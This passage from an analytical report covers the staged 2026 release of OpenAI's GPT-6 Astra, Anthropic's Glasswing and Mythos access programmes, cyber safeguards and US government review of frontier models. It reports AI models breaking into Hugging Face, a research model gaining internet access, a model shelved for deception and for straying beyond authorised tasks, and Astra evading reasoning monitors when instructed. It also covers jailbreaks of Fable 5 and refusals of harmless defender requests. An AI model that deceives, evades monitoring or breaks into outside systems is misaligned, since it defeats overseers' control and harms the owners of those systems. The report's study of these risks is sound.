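Many Plus subscribers also looked for Astra in the wrong part of ChatGPT, which has an ordinary chat window, an agent for longer jobs called Work, and Codex for programming. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* explained that Plus customers could not select Astra in the chat window. Pro, Business and Enterprise customers could select it there, under the name GPT-6 Pro. A Plus subscriber who complained on 5 September that Astra was missing and a reporter who wrote that Plus had it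 could therefore both have been right.

Neither the free version of ChatGPT nor ChatGPT Go, the cheapest paid plan, included Astra. The Free Press Journal overstated access when it reported that Astra was available to all paying customers. Employees with Enterprise accounts might have had to wait, because Astra was off until their company's administrator turned it on.

The date when software developers got access is less certain. GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, made Astra generally available in its programming assistant Copilot on 4 September, so many programmers could use the model that day without an OpenAI account. The following week, an OpenAI page for business customers, *GPT‑6 Astra*, listed the model as available through the API, so the API must have opened to developers between the launch and that week.

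| Customers | When access began | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers with access to Daybreak | 3 September | The most advanced hacking abilities still restricted |
| Pro | 4 September | Work and Codex, and the chat window under another name |
| Enterprise and Business Premium | 4 September | Off by default for Enterprise |
| Plus and Business | 4 September, probably later that day | Account by account; no Astra in the Plus chat window |
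| GitHub Copilot users | 4 September | Certain paid plans |
| API developers | By the week after launch | Exact day uncertain |
| Free and Go | Not included | A different GPT-6 model from 8 October |

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company began to bring GPT-6 to the ordinary chat window on 7 October, and Free and Go users were to get it from the next day. Those users got GPT-6 Luna, while customers on the more expensive plans got GPT-6 Sol and the Pro option continued to use Astra. Because all three models shared the GPT-6 name, people could easily have thought that Astra had reached the general public after five weeks.

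### A second pause and a cancelled model

On 20 September OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company resumed on 1 October, as it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

The pause applied to research. OpenAI kept its next models switched off but continued to launch products, including new ways to use Astra, so customers would hardly have noticed. It released GPT-6 Sol and Luna in Work and Codex on 22 September. On 29 September it introduced GPT-6.1 Sol; a faster Astra service on a new $500 plan; and "dots", agents that run on Astra and keep working between conversations.

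The day before those launches, news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had held Astra back in August because of its capabilities, but it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, which extra limits on customers would not have fixed.

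OpenAI went ahead with the rest of the 6.1 generation. GPT-6.1 Sol reached its first Pro users the day after the report, and GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October.

In mid-November, OpenAI released Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the new models scored about the same as the original Astra on most alignment tests. If that was good enough for release, the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed may have been roughly the original's level. By then OpenAI also required a review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release.

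### How long the steps took, and why

OpenAI issued its first public warning 27 days before the first release. Safety work clearly took up much of that time, and OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. The 27 days do not measure the delay, though, because the company had not announced an earlier launch date and would have needed some time to test and prepare the model anyway. No one can say how much of the delay was due to the Critical finding and how much to the Hugging Face break-in. The Free Press Journal and The Verge, the latter as cited by Infobae, blamed the break-in. OpenAI gave both reasons, and much of its security work addressed both.

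*AI 2027* argues that a company can hold back a model only while it is well ahead. OpenAI delayed Astra even though its own launch tables put three Claude models above it on a general index of ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The delay counts against the argument, but a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the months in the story, and OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol throughout.

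Broad release began one day after the first release. Notebookcheck attributed the staging to Astra's Critical rating, but an OpenAI spokesperson also mentioned computing capacity and called Astra a very large model. The two explanations are hard to separate because a short list of customers would limit both misuse and demand. One day is too short to learn much from how the first organisations used the model, so safety probably explains who got access first better than how long everyone else waited. The complaints may also have sped up the broad release. The slow spread across Plus accounts over the next few days seems to reflect limited capacity or ordinary logistics, as does the decision to leave out Free and Go, since a very large model is expensive to run for people who pay little or nothing.

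The successor arrived about ten and a half weeks after the first release. Safety work certainly delayed this release. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October as planned, customers would have had a new Astra between two and six and a half weeks sooner. The 11-day pause in September and the earlier hold on the large training run may have added to the wait, but there is no way to calculate their combined effect. Other work on a model can continue while one kind of training is stopped, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether the run it restarted on 28 August produced GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or neither.

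## Who gets access first, and how are the limits enforced?

OpenAI gave Astra first to customers of its cybersecurity platform, and Anthropic had made a similar choice with one of its own models five months earlier. Both companies wanted defenders to use the models before attackers could. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as reading private files. Makers who find one first can write a patch, a correction that protects every machine that installs it, before an attacker writes an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Both sides look for the same mistakes, so a model that finds them quickly helps whoever has it earlier.

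Defenders' head start is temporary. Anthropic expected in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. The plan also depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find. If they find flaws much faster than they can fix them, the head start mostly produces a long list of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal.

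### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale. The company had not trained the model for security work. According to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. The skill is therefore hard to leave out of any very good programming model.

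Anthropic restricted the whole model to members of a consortium called Project Glasswing, which at first included about 50 organisations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offered it from a single American region to a list of approved customers. AWS explained in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software came first. Anthropic gave members $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source organisations.

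In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

The newsletter said the caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt", and noted that OpenAI had won attention for GPT-2 in the same way. A company whose model is ahead of its rivals' loses little by announcing it well before selling it. Outsiders can't easily establish the motive, but they can at least use Glasswing's results to judge whether the head start helped defenders.

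### What the defenders found, and what they fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

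Mozilla controls its own code and employs people to repair it, but much open-source software has neither advantage. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious (high or critical). By late May, outside security firms (and, in a few cases, Anthropic) had assessed 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. By then Anthropic had reported roughly 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

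Anthropic offered several explanations for the number of flaws patched so far. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainers 90 days before publishing it, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers also patch flaws without announcing it, so the true number was probably higher. But Anthropic conceded that its reports were adding to the load on overworked maintainers. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked the company to report more slowly.

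In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected outsiders to take its data on trust. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. The evidence is against him on that point, since the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic says it keeps details of unpatched flaws secret because they would help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but it doesn't explain totals that disagree with each other.

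Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found such disagreements in Anthropic's public records in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. The May figures below, for flaws of every severity, combine Anthropic's total with a count by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

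| Flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

By September the 90 days had run out for everything that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 421 repairs came from that batch, maintainers had fixed only about a quarter of it, so Anthropic's first explanation, that it was still early, no longer applied. Unannounced patches and the 245 reports that the ledger lists as withdrawn may account for some of the gap.

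The backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks, because Claude overrates severity. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had graded, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people were evidently finding some of the same flaws independently, so waiting for a human check is also risky.

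Organisations that could repair their own software gained a good deal from the head start. Open-source projects gained much less, because finding flaws faster doesn't give volunteers more time to fix them. Anthropic moved some of its support towards open source. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source projects or automate parts of the process.

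### One model sold as two

By June Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, so it reached at most one in a thousand of them. On 2 June the company also wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no one else who had.

A week later it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model sold as two products (The Hacker News, 2026), at the same price. In Fable 5, automated classifiers sort requests by topic and risk. They flag questions about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation and pass them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 answers many of these requests itself, but only for vetted defenders and operators of critical infrastructure,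 and for some approved biologists.

The two announcements can be reconciled. On 2 June Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but it seems to have accepted less precision in order to release Fable 5, since it promised at the launch to reduce false positives as fast as it could. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that the weaker model takes over in under 5% of sessions. That is an average over all customers, most of whom never ask about hacking, so a security team would presumably be switched to the weaker model far more often.

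Anthropic has kept the arrangement, apart from an interruption when the American government ordered access suspended. Its current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific work by AI agents, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervene. The gap is small, so the public loses very little on that kind of work by using Fable.

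Releasing a restricted version to the public also changed the risks. While Anthropic kept Mythos Preview within Glasswing, outsiders couldn't trick the model into helping them hack, but they also went without its better programming and research. Fable 5 gave the public those benefits after nine weeks. But the hacking ability is now in a product that anyone can buy, and preventing its misuse depends on the filters working.

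### Daybreak's tiers

OpenAI chose the second design for Astra from the start. It sells one model widely and varies what the model will do according to the customer's account. The vetted accounts belong to Daybreak, which has had two tiers since August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that Daybreak Blue offers the general models with looser limits for defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research, for customers whose authorised work includes building exploits or carrying out test attacks on a client's systems.

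The most sensitive work is largely limited to the Red tier. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of OpenAI's own set of advanced requests for ordinary customers and 2.0% for those in the Blue tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Red, completed 95.0%.

Daybreak customers' one-day lead with Astra did little for defence, because they began with the same safeguards as the public. OpenAI opened the advanced cyber work to testers first and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue. The real advantage for defenders was to come from the looser limits in Blue, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measured:

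| Kind of task | Astra, ordinary access | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that a flaw is exploitable | 2.4% completed | 92% |
| Authorised test attacks | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue, Astra also completed all tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws, but only 3.5% of the advanced requests used to measure GPT-5.6-Cyber. A defender with Blue can therefore show that a weakness is real and fix it, while the model still refuses nearly all of the more dangerous requests.

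### How OpenAI enforces the limits

Before they face any technical limits, individuals and organisations apply to Daybreak, prove who they are, and sign legal statements about how they will use the model. From 1 September OpenAI required individual members to protect their accounts with hardware security keys, small devices that make a stolen password much less useful. It also restricts access by what it calls high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions.

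For everyone else, the limits depend largely on what the model has learned to refuse. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in a test (margin of error 88.4 to 94.4%), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was bound to do badly, because other AI models had written the requests as jailbreaks, prompts worded to get round a model's training, and had aimed them at earlier OpenAI models. Half of the requests came from an attacking model that had supplied none of Astra's training examples, which makes it less likely that Astra had memorised the answers.

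OpenAI tested the model alone, without the other protections used in ChatGPT, so the remaining 8.5% doesn't estimate how often attackers succeed there. It does show why refusals aren't enough by themselves, because a determined attacker can try more than once. If 20 attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual figure may differ.

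Classifiers provide a second check. A fast one picks out conversations about hacking or biology, and a slower model then compares the answer with OpenAI's policy and blocks it if it breaks the policy. In higher-risk uses, another kind of classifier reads patterns inside Astra while it is writing and can hold back the answer until a further check is complete.

A series of requests may add up to an attack even when each looks innocent, so OpenAI also judges accounts by their behaviour over time. It can switch a risky account to a stricter setting, in which Astra refuses much of the work that attackers and defenders have in common. It can also close the account or suggest that the user apply for trusted access. OpenAI admits that this approach is imprecise and will flag some defenders.

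OpenAI had four private firms attack its full set of protections, and none found a jailbreak that met its criteria for severity. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and added countermeasures. It expects any model of this type to have some jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request, and hopes to make them slow and expensive to find.

These measures are directed at people. OpenAI has also extended its internal monitoring of reasoning and actions to customers' use of the model with tools, in case Astra does something nobody authorised. The monitor can pause or end a task, but it runs while Astra works, so it may stop a task only after a harmful action has happened.

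Astra's behavioural test results were encouraging. OpenAI built a simulation, based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model given a very hard task could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. It sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to.

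OpenAI replied that these failures came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol overall. It also said it would not accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit without new ways to show that a model behaves well. But as a model's reasoning reveals less, developers have to rely more on how it behaves in tests, which it may recognise as tests. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

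### The cost to legitimate users

Defenders had been complaining about refusals for some time. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them met high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. Astra's ordinary limits continue the problem. Judging by the 2.4% figure, Astra will nearly always refuse a programmer without Daybreak access who wants proof that a flaw in her own code is exploitable.

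OpenAI warned before the launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and would sometimes interrupt work unrelated to security, especially long tasks by agents. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the problem and continue. Through the API, the task stops, so an agent that a company has left running overnight may not finish its work.

Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, defended the limits in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. He said the abilities would help defenders find and fix serious weaknesses, but could also make attackers more effective without appropriate safeguards. This is a reasonable defence of having limits, but it doesn't settle how many harmless requests a company should block to stop one harmful one.

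Some evidence on that trade-off comes from biology, where the nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. A refusal rate alone can therefore make a model look better than it is. OpenAI's cheap GPT-6 Luna refused more of the cyber jailbreaks than the larger GPT-6 Sol did, and OpenAI suspected that this may be because Luna refuses too readily in general.

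### Who is left out

Vetted access tends to favour large firms because they run the software that a company like Anthropic most wants to protect, have security teams that can pass its checks, and can afford the bill. Small organisations may need the help more. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) noted that operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences.

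OpenAI responded to the objection on the day it launched Astra. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support, which OpenAI aimed for customers to use within six months. Water and electricity companies, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers in the United States get priority. By the launch, about 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had Daybreak access, ten times Glasswing's membership in June but far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic had in mind.

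OpenAI has only promised the money, and most of it will go towards use of OpenAI's own models. It also does little for a small water company with nobody to read the results. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since it is pairing access with guided training for a first group of public bodies and water systems.

Both developers also reach smaller organisations through intermediaries. Consultancies such as Accenture and PwC and security companies such as CrowdStrike can use OpenAI's restricted models on behalf of their clients, but only the approved partner has access to the models (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Anthropic has a similar route, in which a customer has Mythos 5 scan its code but receives only certain outputs, such as a description of a flaw or a suggested patch (eSecurity Planet, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*).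 This is probably the most promising way to serve large numbers of defenders, because the developer doesn't have to trust each of them with the full model. However, it makes small organisations dependent on a large one, and they may have to pay its fees.

The geographical gap is wider. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that Glasswing's June expansion included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, all friendly to the United States. Anthropic says it intends to expand the programme much further, and OpenAI planned to extend its subsidies to partner countries within weeks. Countries outside the programmes still benefit, because a patch to Firefox or Linux protects users everywhere. But they get no such protection for the software that runs a local power company or tax office if nobody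 with access has a reason to examine it.

### When the risk comes from a vetted user

Each organisation that joins makes the system a little fairer but also adds accounts that an employee may misuse or a criminal may steal. OpenAI's list of threats includes compromised trusted accounts and use outside the approved scope.

The protections are also weaker for these users. The model completes 95% of advanced requests, so safety in Daybreak Red depends almost entirely on choosing the right customers and noticing when one of them misuses it. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry more risk, both from misuse and from the model's own behaviour, but argues that defenders need them. It tells customers to run the models in isolated environments, specify which systems an agent may access, and have people supervise riskier work.

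Monitoring customers can put their sensitive data at risk. By default, Anthropic keeps what users send to Mythos models for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. A bank that asks the model to search its systems for weaknesses therefore leaves a record of those weaknesses with Anthropic. Forrester pointed out that the government might be able to see such data too. Anthropic plans to run the automated monitoring on records that stay inside the customer's own systems. This option was not yet available when it released Mythos 5.2, but security customers already exempt from data retention could keep their exemption in the meantime.

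## What part do governments play?

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves who got their strongest models first. That month the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already in use, then asked OpenAI to start its next release with customers whose names officials had seen. As of early December, there was still no federal law requiring American developers to get permission before a release.

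### The order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the most advanced AI models. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Officials had argued for weeks over how strict the testing of new models should be and whether to make it compulsory, and they settled on voluntary testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies no authority to create a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

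Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

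The order places the 30-day period before the release to trusted partners, although news reports generally describe it as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

The test covers only hacking. A model that could do most office work but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the process, even if everyone agreed it was AGI.

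### The ban on foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, it received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch the models off for all customers to be sure of complying, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

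The ban's legal basis was export control, which the Commerce Department normally uses to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. American rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so such a ban can affect an office in San Francisco. The new executive order played no part because its framework did not exist yet and compliance would have been voluntary.

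The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later learned that it came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave other models the same problems, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the demonstration could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new.

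Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The government has not published evidence to the contrary.

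Restoring access took longer than the finding seems to justify. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 back to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In the meantime Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

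There is a case for the initial halt, since officials had learned of a hole in the safeguards of a three-day-old model, and shutting off a hosted model is reversible in a way that an attack is not. Officials could easily have defended a pause of a few days while experts compared the finding with what older models could do. But that comparison was not difficult, since Anthropic had run a version of it by the evening of the directive.

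### GPT-5.6 Sol and the first 20 customers

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to start by offering GPT-5.6 to only a few partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

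OpenAI had judged the danger to be lower. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, found bugs in Chrome and Firefox and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Sol therefore fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

The preview opened on 26 June to roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government they were participating, while most newspapers described them as government-approved. OpenAI sent the government names and received feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026).

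On 7 July OpenAI opened the preview to customers worldwide and announced that the public launch would follow two days later. Axios reported that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official told AFP that this was not an approval, because OpenAI had submitted its models voluntarily, CNA reported. The denial is consistent with the executive order, which gives officials no power to license models. In practice the difference is small, because OpenAI had limited the release at the government's request and widened it only after government testing.

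The restricted period lasted 13 days. Government testing may not account for all of it, because OpenAI also used the preview to look for weaknesses and check whether the safeguards interfered with ordinary work.

How freely OpenAI agreed is debatable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government had just imposed export controls on Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. However, Axios' source said OpenAI had already been working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's shutdown.

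### The secret framework and Astra

The White House said in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but did not publish it. The order classifies the test and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that policymakers had expected to see the details.

People briefed on White House meetings disclosed some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Developers must store a model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, log who uses it and limit employees' access. If the limit applies to the developer's own employees, the framework restricts internal deployment for up to a month. Various officials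 conduct the review instead of a single agency.

The framework excludes open-weight models, although a review before release would be most valuable for them because a developer cannot take back published weights. An American company could therefore avoid the process by publishing its weights, though few would give away their best model for that reason.

OpenAI told the administration in August that it would delay Astra, and a White House official stressed to Axios that the company had done so voluntarily. On 2 September Altman confirmed that the government had reviewed the model. He said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

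Brockman told reporters that officials who reviewed Astra had not come back with anything OpenAI needed to change, according to The Next Web (2026). Either good safeguards or an undemanding review could explain that result, and outsiders can't tell which because the government has not published its tests, its findings or the dates of the review. OpenAI's announcement that Astra was safe enough to release refers to the company's policy and does not mention the government.

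OpenAI considered Astra more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it limited Astra to selected customers for only one day, compared with 13 days for Sol. The timing of the government reviews may explain much of the difference. Officials were still testing Sol during its preview, but by September they had a framework for testing a model before its launch. OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards since July.

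### Who should choose the first customers?

OpenAI complied with the arrangement for Sol but objected to it. The company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. If attackers will soon have comparable models, each week a hospital's security team waits for clearance shortens the defenders' head start.

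The argument for government involvement starts from the weakness of companies' self-restraint. OpenAI writes its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and loses sales when it decides to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to go public in 2026, at valuations close to $1 trillion. Intelligence agencies may know things about foreign attackers that neither company knows. The companies also had imperfect control over their models. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic confirmed that its own had done something similar three times, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

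Those break-ins also show a limit of vetting before release. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face during internal testing, so reviewing potential buyers of the finished product would not have stopped them.

Many critics accept that the government should have some role but object to how it has used its power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, complained that it had no consistent rules. A company that the government turns down has no published criteria to cite and nowhere to appeal. Smaller developers that the White House did not invite to its meetings are at a further disadvantage because they don't know what the framework contains.

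Anthropic's history with the administration makes favouritism a reasonable worry. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic then received a binding order, while OpenAI received a request. But unlike OpenAI's model, Fable 5 was already on sale, and someone had reported a specific flaw in it. The government also delayed OpenAI's model for nearly two weeks. The evidence doesn't establish that officials punished Anthropic, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the rules aren't public.

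Foreign users had the least say. The directive of 12 June cut them off because of their nationality, regardless of how they used the models. When Mythos 5 came back, American organisations got it first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its partners abroad on 30 June. Sol's first customers were also based in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool through which foreign staff might reach a restricted model, and to be ready to block access or switch to another model. A business in Germany or India that builds its work around an American model now has to plan for the possibility that the US government will cut off its access without notice.

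Anthropic argues that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. It also objected to the standard officials had apparently applied, that one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model. Every current model has some jailbreaks, so no developer could release anything under that standard. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale that would grade a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first measure. A shared scale would give officials a threshold for acting, though companies that write their own scale may set the threshold too high.

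### Checks in Britain and Europe

Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The system card OpenAI published on launch day also lists the institute's evaluations of Astra's alignment and of how well people can monitor its reasoning. These tests add an independent check and cover more than hacking. But the institute depends on companies' cooperation and cannot stop a release.

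The European Union has stronger powers, though it mostly uses them after a model is released. Under its AI Act (2024), developers of the most capable models must notify the European Commission and reduce serious risks, but they don't need permission to launch. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself, demand that the developer restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. The Act largely exempts models that a company uses only for its own research, so a developer that kept its best model in-house, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, would face little European scrutiny.

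### What Washington had in force or under discussion by December

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The auditors may look at models before release, but the commitments are voluntary and give the government no power to stop a launch.

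Members of Congress have put forward three proposals that would. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They differ in what else the government could require:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | In force, voluntary | Test a model for up to 30 days and help choose its early users |
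| Export controls | In force, compulsory | Bar foreign nationals immediately |
| White House accord | In force, voluntary | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Block a dangerous model, but set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Withhold the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Block a dangerous model, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

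The MONITOR Act would require developers to wait for the regulator's approval before launching a model, so a slow or understaffed office could delay a model without finding anything wrong with it. If the regulator could only block launches, it would have to act before each one, and a slow office would let dangerous models through.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address internal deployment, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could presumably see a model long before customers did. The bill has one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed it in early December, those measures would not have taken effect until mid-2028, and the *AI 2027* team thinks AGI may well exist by then.

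## How many copies can run at first?

Once a company is free to release a model, its chips limit how much work the model can do. Forecasters usually express that limit as a number of human-equivalent workers, which they find with a single division:

> human-equivalent workers = tokens the developer can generate per day ÷ tokens needed for one human working day

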